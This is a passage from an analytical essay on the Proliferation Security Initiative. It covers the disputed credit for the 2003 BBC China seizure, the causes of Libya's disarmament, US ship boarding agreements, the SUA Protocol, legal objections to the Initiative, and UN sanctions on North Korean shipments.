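### Boese's findings and the change of wording

In July 2005 Boese reported in the magazine Arms Control Today that two people familiar with the case disagreed with the official version. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation from 2001 to 2004, said the operation was "separate" from the Initiative and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was in the Initiative's "spirit" but was not one of its operations. The official was anonymous, so the remark is hard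 to weigh. Wolf is a stronger witness because he held the relevant post at the time. He also had no obvious wish to belittle the Initiative, which he called a "very important initiative if made to work".

The official wording had changed by the time the article came out. On 31 May 2005, at an event for the Initiative's second anniversary, Rice said only that it had provided the "framework for action" for intercepting the ship. Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the department did not want to give the Initiative sole credit because it had been at an early stage and other efforts against Libya and Khan had contributed. Kerr (2005), a colleague of Boese's at the Arms Control Association, noted in the blog post *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* that Rice's description had changed in four days and wondered why. The association publicized the dispute on the day of Rice's speech, presumably too late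 to affect it. But Boese had interviewed Wolf on 25 May, so the department may have heard that a story was coming.

Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary for arms control, told Boese that it was impossible to say whether an interdiction by several participating countries was due to the Initiative, and that the government would count any such operation as a success for it. He called counting operations a "bizarre measure" of the Initiative's worth.

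Rademaker had a point, since the Initiative has no staff or headquarters and so keeps no case files that would identify an operation as its own. But this rule credits the Initiative with whatever its members do together. Some 60 countries had endorsed the Initiative by then, so the rule would cover a large share of the world's interdictions, including many that would have happened anyway.

People inside the CIA disagreed too. George Tenet, its director at the time, wrote in a memoir that catching the BBC China had "almost nothing to do with that program", meaning the Initiative. Stephen Kappes, who led the American side of the secret talks, called the Initiative "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Tobey quotes both. Both men had an interest in crediting the agency's years of work on Khan, which makes Kappes's praise of the Initiative harder to dismiss. They may also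 have been talking about different things. The Initiative had no part in finding the ship, which was intelligence work, but getting it into port required Germany and Italy to agree quickly, and the Initiative could have helped with that.

### What would show that the coalition made a difference

Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, thinks that the governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the Initiative if they had had the same intelligence. Tobey also thinks that the Initiative almost certainly made stopping it easier, because Germany and Italy were founding members. This is an informed opinion from someone sympathetic to the policy, but Tobey cites no document or conversation to support it.

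Tobey's general argument is easier to test. Before 2003, American officials had often tracked illicit shipments and failed to stop them, because the goods moved faster than diplomats could act. The Initiative was supposed to fix this by settling in advance whom to call and what each government could authorize. If it did so for the BBC China, the three governments' records should contain evidence of it. The records would show whom the Americans telephoned in Berlin and Rome, whether they knew those people from the Initiative's meetings, how long each government took to answer, and whether anyone cited the Statement of Interdiction Principles when deciding.

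None of this is public, and the circumstantial evidence is mixed. Officials from the founding states had met three times since June, so they may well have known whom to call. But the Statement was only a month old when the ship reached Taranto, and the participants were still working out practical arrangements the following spring. Germany had also stopped such cargoes before the Initiative existed. In April 2003, the aluminium tubes aboard the Ville de Virgo got no further than Egypt, which was not one of the founders.

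Neither a single case nor a list of successful interdictions can show whether the Initiative made a difference. A proper test would compare all the interdiction requests governments made to one another before and after 2003, including those they refused and those that came too late. If states that endorsed the Initiative began to agree more often or faster than before, and other states did not, the Initiative would deserve credit.

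The BBC China seizure probably depended mostly on the agents inside Khan's network and the shipowner's cooperation, while the Initiative saved some time and explanation. Even so, months after Boese's article, *Who "Won" Libya?*, a careful study by Jentleson and Whytock in *International Security*, still used the official label and called the operation a "PSI interdiction".

### The road to 19 December

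Libya's dealings with the United States and Britain began well before the seizure. The main obstacle at first was the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. The table combines dates from Tobey, Jentleson and Whytock, and *They Will Laugh at Us*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1999 | Libya hands over two Lockerbie suspects for trial |
| May 1999 | Secret talks with the United States and Britain begin |
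| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Libya pays Khan for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges |
| March 2003 | Libya approaches MI6 about its weapons programmes; the invasion of Iraq begins |
| April to August 2003 | Three meetings in Europe make little progress |
| August 2003 | Libya agrees to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families |
| Early September 2003 | Qaddafi receives American and British intelligence officers in Tripoli |
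| 3 or 4 October 2003 | The BBC China reaches Taranto |
| 7 October 2003 | A British officer tells the Libyans about the seizure |
| 19–29 October 2003 | American and British weapons experts make their first visit |
| 20 November 2003 | The two services give Libya a recording of Khan discussing its programme |
| 1–12 December 2003 | The experts return, and Libya admits to a nuclear weapons programme |
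| 13 December 2003 | American troops capture Saddam Hussein |
| 19 December 2003 | Libya renounces its programmes |

By September the talks were stuck on verification. Kappes had told the Libyans that the United States would offer nothing until it could see the programmes. Qaddafi denied having such weapons and grew angry at the word "inspections", but said "visits" by experts might be acceptable. No visit had been scheduled when the ship reached Italy, but the experts were in Libya within about two weeks. This sequence suggests that the seizure broke the deadlock, but the seizure cannot explain why Libya started talking, because the talks had begun six months before it.

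### Proof that Libya could not deny

The best argument for the seizure is that it ended Libya's denials. In January 2003 Libya's foreign minister dismissed talk of a nuclear weapons programme as "CIA propaganda". On 7 October Mark Allen, the senior British intelligence officer in the talks, showed the Libyans evidence from the ship. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began.

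This excuse was partly believable, because Libya had ordered the centrifuges more than a year before it approached MI6, and very few Libyans can have known about the negotiations. But the shipments from the Malaysian factory continued while Libya was discussing disarmament (Gertz 2004), and Libya had months in which it could have cancelled the order.

An official American commission on intelligence called the seizure "a critical factor in Tripoli's decision to open up its weapons programs" to outside scrutiny. An official British inquiry found that the seizure let the two governments confront Libya while it was still deciding whether to make a full admission. Both findings concern disclosure and are more modest than Bolton's suggestion that the seizure may have settled the decision to disarm.

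The October visit supports the modest version. The Libyan hosts gave the experts information about missiles and chemical weapons, but maintained that their nuclear work was for power. Some of the hosts seemed to suspect that Qaddafi had arranged the visit to test their loyalty. The experts got a few more admissions by packing their bags and threatening to leave, but they went home unsure whether Libya had decided to give anything up.

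Another piece of intelligence changed this. At a hotel in the Cotswolds on 20 November, Kappes gave the Libyans a compact disc of a conversation between Khan and Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, which the CIA had bugged in Casablanca in February 2002. Tenet thought that around this time the Libyans realized there was no turning back. At the next visit they acknowledged a weapons programme and produced the warhead designs they had bought from Khan. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that throughout 2003 Libya admitted only what it had learned the other side already knew. The cargo was thus the first of several proofs, and without the recording Libya might have gone on conceding missiles and chemicals while hiding its centrifuges.

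### Keeping the seizure quiet

Keeping the seizure secret may have mattered as much as the evidence. Bolton, who knew about the ship but not about the talks, planned a press conference to present the seizure as a triumph for the Initiative. Robert Joseph, who handled counterproliferation at the White House, argued for keeping it secret as leverage with the Libyans. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, agreed, and Tenet stopped the press conference.

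The officials' recorded fears for the talks were about publicity. Tobey writes that a leak would have embarrassed Qaddafi and probably driven him out of the negotiations, and would have made the talks politically impossible to sustain in Washington. Joseph believed the talks succeeded because the State and Defense Departments did not know about the last round. The seizure also carried a risk, since it gave anyone in Washington who distrusted Qaddafi a good reason to stop talking to him.

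*They Will Laugh at Us* uses this episode to argue that Libya had faced serious threats since the American air strikes of 1986 but lacked confidence that giving up its weapons would make it safer. Qaddafi suspected that the Americans wanted a confession to use as grounds for an attack. The two governments told only the Libyans that they had found the centrifuge parts, which showed that they were not looking for a pretext. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who took part in the talks, later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

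Saif had an interest in describing the deal as one between "friends and sincere people", as he put it to Time magazine. But during the experts' October visit, his father asked Kappes whether the United States would keep its commitments if he disarmed, which fits Saif's account. If Saif was right, the press conference Bolton wanted for the Initiative could have prevented the disarmament he later credited to it.

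### Sanctions and the Lockerbie settlement

The case that sanctions disarmed Libya starts in 1998, when the United States and Britain separated their demands. They tied United Nations sanctions to the Lockerbie case, and the United States kept its own sanctions until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya could settle one dispute at a time and get something for each. It handed over the suspects, and the Security Council suspended the UN sanctions. Secret talks with the United States began the following month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that Libya offered at the first session to end its weapons programmes.

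The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer because, as Jentleson and Whytock explain, intelligence reports showed no imminent threat and the families of the Lockerbie victims wanted that case settled first. The Bush administration also put the Lockerbie case first. The families' settlement came in August 2003, which left the weapons as the main obstacle to normal relations.

Libya had good economic reasons to want those relations. In 2003 it was producing half as much oil as it had at its 1970s peak, its equipment was rusting, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Kappes recalled a modern clinic standing idle because the country had too few trained people to run it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, found that an influential group around Qaddafi had argued for trading the nuclear programme for an end to Libya's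 isolation. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the deal as long in the making.

This is probably the best explanation of why Libya wanted an agreement at all, but it explains 2003 less well. American sanctions had been hurting Libya since the 1980s, and Libya made its biggest nuclear purchase two or three years after offering to disarm. Qaddafi seems to have been pursuing a settlement and a bomb at the same time, in case one failed. Sanctions also don't explain why he let the experts in that October, since the Security Council had lifted the UN sanctions for good in September and the American ones had not changed.

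### Fear after the invasion of Iraq

In the 2004 election campaign, Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney presented Libya's disarmament as a result of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Cheney often pointed out that Qaddafi agreed to disarm five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Douglas Feith, an undersecretary of defense, made a more careful version of the argument. He told Gertz that Qaddafi had been trying for years to get off the American list of rogue states without really opening up, and that the fate of the Taliban and Saddam persuaded him that half-measures had become too dangerous.

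Libya approached MI6 in the month of the invasion of Iraq, and graffiti in Tripoli read "Today, Saddam. Tomorrow, Qaddafi." Joseph, who negotiated the final statement in London on 16 December, sensed that Saddam's capture weighed heavily on the Libyans. Critics reply that Libya made contact before the invasion began, but this objection is weak because the invasion was already widely expected.

The stronger objection is that fear also made Qaddafi less willing to confess. He told his foreign minister that if Libya came forward, "they will laugh at us and document that we have WMD", which he believed had happened to Saddam. After Saddam's capture, Libya asked to postpone its announcement and wanted new assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow the regime. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had to make a half-hour telephone call to get the agreement moving again. Libya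 had also admitted to its nuclear weapons programme by 12 December, the day before the capture, which Cheney's five-day account omits.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor in Libya's concessions but "probably not the most important one". They accept that the Iraq war had a demonstration effect, but note that it also tied down American troops, which could have made an attack on Libya less likely. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said that Saddam's capture "didn't have anything to do" with the concessions.

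### A programme that was failing anyway

Libya may also have given up something of little value. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that the programme failed repeatedly over three decades. She blames the weakness of the Libyan state, which could buy equipment but had trouble using it. The unopened boxes that inspectors found in January 2004 are consistent with her account. Some officials she interviewed agreed that the programme had not amounted to much and thought Libya had done well out of the deal.

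Others, including Saif and Matuq, told her that Libya had been about five years from a nuclear weapon. She considers this unrealistic, but Qaddafi's decision depended on what he and his advisers believed at the time. By 2005 many Libyan officials felt cheated by the deal, so they had a reason to exaggerate what they had given up. Still, the government would hardly have paid Khan at least $100 million for a new plant if it had thought its programme was hopeless.

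The programme's weakness and the seizure may both have helped persuade Libya to disarm. Because Libya could not make centrifuges itself, it depended almost entirely on Khan for the rotors and other parts it was still missing. The seizure showed that Western intelligence knew what he was shipping, and when. Tobey thinks the quality of the intelligence probably convinced the Libyans that they could not have finished the programme even if they had tried. If so, the contents of the five containers mattered less than the evidence that the rest of the order might never arrive.

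### What the seizure did to Khan's network

Bolton and other officials also said that the seizure helped to expose Khan. The CIA and MI6 had already been inside the network for years, but they needed evidence that they could show to other governments. The CIA could use stolen drawings in private, as Tenet had with President Musharraf of Pakistan, but using them in public would have revealed how much access the CIA had.

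The cargo was much easier to use as evidence. Anyone could examine the aluminium parts, and the boxes carried the name of the factory that had made the parts. According to RUSI, this physical evidence let the two governments show what they knew about the network without compromising some of their sources and methods. On 6 October, within three days of the ship's arrival in Italy, Armitage met Musharraf in Islamabad with stronger evidence than Tenet had shown, and urged him to act. In November the CIA and MI6 took the matter to the Malaysian police.

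Before the seizure, the CIA warned Urs Tinner and its other sources that Khan would probably suspect an informer, and both governments accepted that they might no longer be able to watch the network. That risk was justified only if they could close the network down soon after the seizure. Early in 2004 Pakistan arrested Khan, who confessed on television.

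## The boarding agreements and the dispute over their legality

The BBC China reached Taranto because its owner agreed to send it there. If the owner had refused, the United States would have needed permission from Antigua and Barbuda, the ship's probable flag state, and the two governments had no arrangement for settling such a request within two days. In February 2004 the United States began signing boarding agreements, bilateral treaties that set out how one state asks to board ships registered in the other and how quickly the other must answer. Liberia signed first, and ten more states, including Antigua and Barbuda, had signed by the end of 2010.

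Persbo and Davis trace boarding treaties back to Britain's nineteenth-century campaign against the slave trade. The new ones follow American agreements against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*, and the one with Panama is an amendment to a 2002 arrangement with the US Coast Guard. Under the law of the sea, such a treaty provides grounds for boarding, which the non-binding Statement of Interdiction Principles could not.

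### The agreement with Liberia

Liberia was an obvious first partner. About 1,500 oceangoing ships flew its flag in early 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, and only Panama, with nearly 5,000, had more. Liberia was emerging from nearly 15 years of civil war, but a company in the United States ran its shipping registry. MarineLink reported that the registry's representatives worked with the State Department on the draft agreement. The company also consents to boardings as Liberia's agent, so American officials who want to search a Liberian ship make the request within the United States.

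Ahlström found the Liberian agreement almost identical in substance to the one the Marshall Islands signed six months later, except that Liberia has two hours to answer a boarding request and the Marshall Islands have four. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) gives the full procedure.

The agreement covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, their delivery systems and "related materials". The last term means equipment, materials or technology "of whatever nature or type" that are related to such weapons and destined for use in them. The agreement has no list of goods, so whether a pump counts depends on where it is going, and an officer needs evidence about the buyer as well as the cargo. The shipment must also be going to or from a state or group that is trying to acquire, or is trading in,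 such weapons or their delivery systems, or is "believed to be" doing so. The agreement does not specify whose belief counts. The buyer need not have broken a treaty. Yemen's Scuds would probably have met this definition, since Scuds can carry chemical or nuclear warheads.

Requests pass between the Commandant of the Coast Guard, the designated office for the United States, and the Commissioner of Maritime Affairs, the designated office for the Marshall Islands. A request should give the ship's name, position, home port, and ports of origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. An official may make it by telephone but must confirm it by fax or e-mail. Both sides must keep someone available at all hours to handle requests.

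The flag state first checks that the ship is on its register. If it is, the flag state can let the other side search, send its own officers, search jointly, or refuse. A refusal is final, and the flag state does not have to justify it. Newspapers gave a different impression at the time. The Southeast Missourian ran the headline *Agreement gives US Navy search rights over thousands of ships*, although the registry pointed out that American forces would still have to contact it before boarding.

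The new element in the treaty is deemed consent, under which the flag state agrees in advance that failing to answer a boarding request in time counts as permission. Without such a treaty, a warship cannot treat silence as permission, which was the problem Germany had with Turkey over the Roseline A.

### A request on the clock

Suppose a freighter registered in Liberia leaves the Suez Canal for Tripoli with centrifuge casings in its containers, and its owner will not cooperate. An American destroyer finds it in international waters at 8:00 a.m.

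| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 8.15 | The Coast Guard telephones the registry, gives the details and the basis for suspicion, and confirms them by e-mail |
| 8.20 | The registry acknowledges the request, which starts the two hours |
| 8.20 to 10.20 | The registry checks the ship's nationality and may consent, refuse or propose another way of searching |
| 10.20 | If the registry has not answered, the Americans may board |

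A freighter making 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours and 60 in four. That distance hardly matters if the ship is two days from port. But if the destroyer found the freighter 20 miles outside Libya's territorial sea, the freighter could enter that sea before the two or four hours ran out, and the agreement applies only beyond any state's territorial sea.

The two hours begin when the registry acknowledges the request, not when the United States makes it. The registry is supposed to acknowledge a request immediately, but the Marshall Islands text sets no deadline for this and has no provision for a registry that never responds. A flag state that wanted to obstruct a search could therefore withhold its acknowledgement, though it could achieve the same result by openly refusing the request.

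Deemed consent also gives the Americans less authority than express consent. If the registry agrees to a boarding, it can authorize them to detain the ship, cargo and crew if they find evidence of proliferation. If it doesn't reply, they may inspect the ship's papers, question the people on board and search the ship, but the clause covering this case does not mention detention. An American captain who found such evidence would probably still need to reach the registry before taking the ship anywhere.

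A separate clause covers a ship that claims the flag state's nationality but shows no flag or markings and says it has no papers. A boarding party may go aboard at once to look for documents. If it finds none, the flag state will not object to the other party treating the ship as stateless. The Spaniards faced much the same situation with the So San, and the clause reads as though the drafters had that case in mind. The agreement does not cover a ship on the Marshall Islands register while it is also registered in a country outside the agreement under a bareboat charter, a lease of the ship without its crew.

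### Who keeps the cargo, and who pays for a mistake

The flag state has the "primary right" to exercise jurisdiction over the ship, the cargo and the crew, including seizure and prosecution. It may waive this right and let American law apply, which would often be the practical choice for a small state with few prosecutors. Officials can give the waiver orally and put it in writing later. The state that exercises jurisdiction disposes of the cargo under its own law and may share the proceeds of any sale with the other state.

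The agreement allows boarding teams to carry arms. They may use force only to protect officials and their vessels, or when someone obstructs them in their duties, and then no more than is reasonably necessary. They must consider the ship's location, so that a search in a busy shipping lane does not put other vessels at risk. The master must get an early chance to call the owner or the flag state, and must receive the information needed to file a claim.

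A shipowner can claim for damage, loss or undue delay if the ship did nothing to justify the measures taken against it. The boarding state's domestic law governs such claims, consistent with international law. An owner whose ship the US Navy searched by mistake would have to rely on American law. There is no fund, scale of payments or tribunal. If a boarding party acts improperly or breaches the agreement, the two governments must consult about compensation when either asks.

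The cost of mistakes also affects interdictions other than boardings at sea. In a 2013 study for SIPRI, Aaron Dunne found that enforcement agencies in a number of participating states had to pay for an interdiction if the goods turned out to be legal, and that these agencies had become reluctant to pursue suspect cargoes. Some would act only on evidence of an offence, though the Statement of Interdiction Principles requires only reasonable suspicion. A customs officer at such an agency may refuse a request that the law allows, and a faster procedure for making requests would not change that.

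### What the other states agreed to

| State | Signed | Time to answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 11 February 2004 | 2 hours | Consent to board and search |
| Panama | 12 May 2004 | 2 hours | Consent to board and search |
| Marshall Islands | 13 August 2004 | 4 hours | Consent to board and search |
| Belize | 4 August 2005 | 2 hours, after up to 2 hours to acknowledge | Consent only after further steps |

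Croatia signed on 1 June 2005 and Cyprus that July. Malta signed in 2007, as did Mongolia, which is landlocked but has a shipping register. The Bahamas followed in 2008, and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010. Dunne lists the same eleven states in April 2013.

Belize bargained for more protection than the Marshall Islands had. Under the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005), the response period again starts when the request is acknowledged, but Belize has up to two hours to acknowledge it. Belize can also ask for more information or more time. If it does not answer, the Americans must call back to find out why. They may board without an answer only if they cannot reach anyone, and at first only to check the ship's papers. Once satisfied that the ship is Belizean, they may question the crew and search.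 An official in Belize can therefore prevent deemed consent by answering the telephone and asking for another day.

Belize also narrowed the definition of a suspect shipment. Its agreement covers "illicit" transportation of weapons and related materials, but does not specify which law a shipment must break to be illicit. It also omits the Marshall Islands agreement's reference to countries believed to be seeking weapons. Belize could reasonably have refused to treat the So San's cargo as illicit, since Yemen was free to buy it. The agreement has no clause for waiving jurisdiction in favour of American courts.

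These differences probably reflect how much each government worried about its sovereignty. Because of them, one cannot assume that silence means consent under every agreement, or consent to the same thing. The boarding party also depends on the captain's cooperation. In 2011, a ship's operator refused a search that Belize had authorized.

### Why open registries matter

Most of these partners run open registries, the flags of convenience that foreign shipowners pay to use. Because a few small states register so much of the world's fleet, the United States could gain access to thousands of ships through a handful of negotiations. But the fees are an important source of foreign currency for many of these states, and Persbo and Davis expected that the United States would have to offer them something in return.

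American officials measured their progress by tonnage. In May 2004 Arms Control Today reported that Panama, Liberia and the Initiative's full participants together had almost half of the world's shipping tonnage. In August the U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) put the share of the commercial fleet open to boarding and search at more than 50 per cent. After Croatia and Cyprus had signed, the department put it at more than 60 per cent.

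The August figure overstated what the agreements had achieved, because it included the fleets of the Initiative's other partners, such as Germany and Japan, which had promised only to "seriously consider" a request and had no deadline for answering. A better measure is the share of the world fleet held by states that have signed a boarding agreement. In 2021 Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands had almost 40 per cent by deadweight tonnage, the weight that ships can carry, according to the encyclopedia article *Open registry*. Malta, the Bahamas and Cyprus, which have also signed, add to that share. The three big registries were still the largest in December 2025, and by May 2026 Liberia's was the largest, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*.

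Tonnage is also a poor guide to which ships carry smuggled goods, because much of it is supertankers and ore carriers, which smugglers don't use for centrifuge parts. A government that sends missiles on its own freighter can avoid registering the ship in a country that has signed an agreement. The agreements are more likely to help catch a smuggler who books container space on a commercial line, since the line chooses the ship and therefore the flag.

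A registry can also help by cancelling a ship's registration. In January 2026 the American military seized the M Sophia, a tanker linked to Venezuela, and described it as stateless. According to MarineLink, Panama said it had cancelled the ship's registration a year earlier. A ship that has lost its flag and not found another has no flag state to ask for permission to board. The seizure concerned sanctions, not weapons of mass destruction, but a registry could use the same power against a ship that carried weapons parts.

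### Resolution 1540

Bilateral agreements bind only the two states that sign them, and the Initiative's members also wanted a rule that applied to all states. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all member states, including those that had refused any involvement in the Initiative.

The resolution is mainly about what governments do at home. They must not help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such groups to produce, acquire or transport them. They must also account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit and transshipment. The resolution defines "related materials" by reference to treaties, multilateral arrangements and national control lists, which is more precise than anything in the Statement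 of Interdiction Principles.

These duties matter for interdiction because, as Dunne writes, the vast majority of the Initiative's cases involve containers of dual-use goods that are about to leave the exporting country or waiting to change ships. Resolution 1540 required every state to control foreign goods passing through its ports, which most national laws had not covered.

Resolution 1540 gave warships no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas without the flag state's consent. An early American draft called on states to interdict shipments, but China, which has a veto, insisted on removing the word. The final text calls instead for "cooperative action" to prevent illicit trafficking, in accordance with each state's own law and international law. The American agreements with the Marshall Islands and Belize both cite the paragraph containing this call in their preambles. The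 Initiative's members welcomed it at their anniversary meeting in Kraków, and it was useful to them as a sign of political support.

### The SUA Protocol

The other multilateral route went through the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. After Palestinian gunmen hijacked the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, governments negotiated the 1988 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (SUA Convention), which requires its parties to prosecute or extradite people who seize or attack ships. By 2004 the convention had 95 parties, and Britain and other states were working to make transporting weapons of mass destruction an offence under it. Their work led to a Protocol, which states adopted in London in October 2005.

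The Protocol makes it a crime to knowingly transport a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon by ship. It is also a crime to transport equipment specially designed for producing nuclear material, if the person transporting it knows it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside international safeguards. The Protocol covers dual-use goods that contribute significantly to such a weapon only if the person transporting them intends them for that use. A ship's officer who believes the cargo is machine parts commits no offence.

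Tahir, who had the centrifuge parts loaded in Dubai, would probably have been guilty under these rules, because Libya was hiding its enrichment programme from inspectors. The So San's crew probably would not have been, because their missiles had conventional warheads and a prosecutor would have had to show that someone intended the missiles to carry nuclear, chemical or biological ones.

The Protocol's boarding procedure resembles that of the American bilateral agreements, except that a party does not accept deemed consent merely by joining. The flag state may authorize a search, carry it out alone or jointly, or refuse. A party can declare in advance that other parties may board its ships if it does not answer within four hours of acknowledging a request, or that they may board without waiting. If it makes neither declaration, other parties need its express permission. The flag state keeps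 jurisdiction over the ship and cargo unless it agrees otherwise. The Protocol is stricter than the bilateral agreements about mistaken searches, because it makes states liable for damage when their suspicion proves unfounded, provided the ship did nothing to justify the search.

The Protocol needed only twelve states to join before it could enter into force, but it did not do so until July 2010. About fifty states had joined by the early 2020s, including the United States in 2015, but not China or India. The parent convention has more than three times as many parties. The bilateral agreements have been more useful to the United States because they came into force within months and three of the first partners accepted deemed consent from the start.

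### The objections

China and Russia both questioned the Initiative's legality early on. Bolton went to Moscow in January 2004 to seek Russia's support but did not reach an agreement. Russia joined on 31 May, saying that it would take part with consideration for international law and its own legislation. Ahlström reports no change to the Statement of Interdiction Principles that would explain the decision. Russia may have decided that it could protect its interests better from inside. China, India and Indonesia stayed out.

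Critics objected most often on grounds of freedom of navigation. China, Iran and North Korea argued that members were claiming a right to stop ships on the high seas, and North Korea called this piracy. The objection doesn't apply to the boarding agreements, because a flag state may let another state's navy board its ships and may give permission in advance. The principles themselves don't call for boarding foreign ships on the high seas without consent either. The critics were objecting to what members might do, and their fear was understandable because Spanish marines had boarded the So San by force.

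The Initiative's critics had a better case about the territorial sea. Under Article 23 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, ships carrying nuclear or other dangerous substances must take special precautions during innocent passage, which implies that they have the right to it. Ahlström concludes that a dangerous cargo alone does not make a ship's passage non-innocent. Some coastal states have argued the opposite about radioactive cargoes, saying that an accident would threaten their security. Some state practice also supports the Initiative. Greece stopped the Baltic Sky in its territorial waters in June 2003, and Persbo and Davis cite the case to support their more permissive reading of the law.

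Critics also called the Initiative selective because its members choose their own targets. Ahlström contrasts this with the International Court of Justice's ruling in Nicaragua v. United States that a state's armaments are limited only by rules it has accepted. The nuclear powers in the coalition also intended to keep moving their own weapons by sea. The SUA Protocol contains a similar distinction. It exempts nuclear shipments to or from parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the transfer is consistent with that treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, cannot use the exemption for its own trade. Some Indian commentators also opposed joining the Initiative because they saw it as an American campaign against Iran.

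The Initiative's defenders can answer that every policy against proliferation has to distinguish between buyers, since nobody needs to intercept centrifuge parts bound for an inspected British enrichment plant. That is a fair reason to treat some buyers differently, but not to let the members choose which ones without any outside check. The definition in the Marshall Islands agreement has the same weakness, though that agreement at least lets the flag state look at the evidence and refuse the boarding.

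Indonesia objected mainly to how the Initiative was set up. In March 2006 its foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, said that a group of nations had started it outside any multilateral process, and that it violated the law of the sea. Indonesia had particular reason to be suspicious because in the spring of 2004 the United States had proposed extending the Initiative with a regional maritime programme that would have used American special forces to police the Strait of Malacca. Indonesia and Malaysia, whose coasts lie along the strait, rejected the proposal.

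The members replied that a 1992 presidential statement of the Security Council, which the Statement of Interdiction Principles cites, had already declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace. This is a weak answer, since such a statement does not authorize anyone to stop a ship. Persbo and Davis wanted the Council to give states jurisdiction over weapons trafficking beyond the territorial sea, as they already have over piracy, with safeguards for flag states. They expected China and Russia to be hard to persuade, and the argument over the word "interdict" suggests they were right.

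### Boarding without consent

Some lawyers have argued that a state could stop a weapons shipment in self-defence without the flag state's permission. Flag states had rejected this argument when France used it during the Algerian war. Israel made the same argument in January 2002, when its forces seized the freighter Karine A, which was carrying a large cargo of conventional arms in the Red Sea. Israel said that the arms were for the Palestinian Authority and that it was acting against an imminent threat.

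Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether a state may also strike before an attack begins is highly controversial. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq from making plutonium for a bomb, and the Security Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. A freighter carrying parts for a reactor or an enrichment plant is a more distant danger than the finished facility, so seizing it would be hard to justify as self-defence. When the BBC China was intercepted, Libya was still some way from enriching uranium, and no government could have called the cargo an imminent attack.

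Persbo and Davis also consider necessity, a doctrine that excuses an illegal act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". They think it could cover a nuclear device on its way to terrorists. It would rarely cover a single shipment of components, because the intercepting state would have to know how far along the buyer's programme was and how much the shipment would add to it. After the search for Iraq's weapons, few governments would accept American intelligence on such questions without proof. Persbo and Davis add that necessity is a last resort, so a coalition could not routinely base its operations on it.

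The Initiative's official position does not depend on either doctrine, since its members claim only the powers they already had. Dunne adds that members interpret the law differently and that the Initiative does not require them to agree. This approach has made it easier for states to join, and it answers most of the charge of piracy. It also limits the coalition to acting where it has consent. Cambodia, where the So San was registered, had endorsed the Initiative by April 2013 but had not signed a boarding agreement. If a North Korean freighter sails under its own flag and avoids other countries' ports, only North Korea can give the members permission to board.

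## North Korean shipments by sea and air

North Korean shipments were especially hard to stop because the country could send cargo on ships flying its own flag and refuse permission to board them. From 2006 the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's arms trade, so governments that found North Korean missiles no longer had to release them, as the United States had to do with those on the So San. But the Council never allowed navies to board North Korean ships without North Korea's consent.

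### What the Security Council allowed

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. It banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. To enforce the ban, it called on states to take "cooperative action including through inspection of cargo", as quoted in the first full report of the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions from 2009. The resolution did not specify who should search which cargo, or where.

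North Korea tested a second device on 25 May 2009, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009), adopted on 12 June, filled in the procedure. It extended the ban to all North Korean arms exports, including small arms, and gave states the following instructions:

1. Inspect cargo going to or from North Korea in their own territory, including seaports and airports, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it contains banned goods.
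2. Inspect suspect ships on the high seas, with the consent of the flag state.
3. If the flag state does not consent, it must direct the ship to a convenient port, where the local authorities will inspect it.
4. Seize and dispose of any banned goods they find.
5. Refuse fuel and other services to North Korean ships that they have reasonable grounds to suspect, except for humanitarian reasons or until someone has inspected the cargo.
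6. Report a flag state that does not cooperate to the Council's sanctions committee.

The first two are requests, since the text only "calls upon" states to inspect. The others are binding. A flag state that refuses a boarding must therefore send its ship to port, but nobody else may enforce that duty at sea. The Council acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. To let a navy board against a flag state's will, it would have needed Article 42, which covers military action.

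After another nuclear test in September 2017, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) kept the requirement for flag-state consent but added a penalty. If the flag state neither consents nor orders the ship to port, or if the ship disobeys that order, the sanctions committee must consider blacklisting the ship. If the committee blacklists it, the flag state must deregister it. This is a real threat to ships under flags of convenience, which would become stateless and open to boarding, but it has little effect on ships registered in North Korea, because only North Korea can deregister them.

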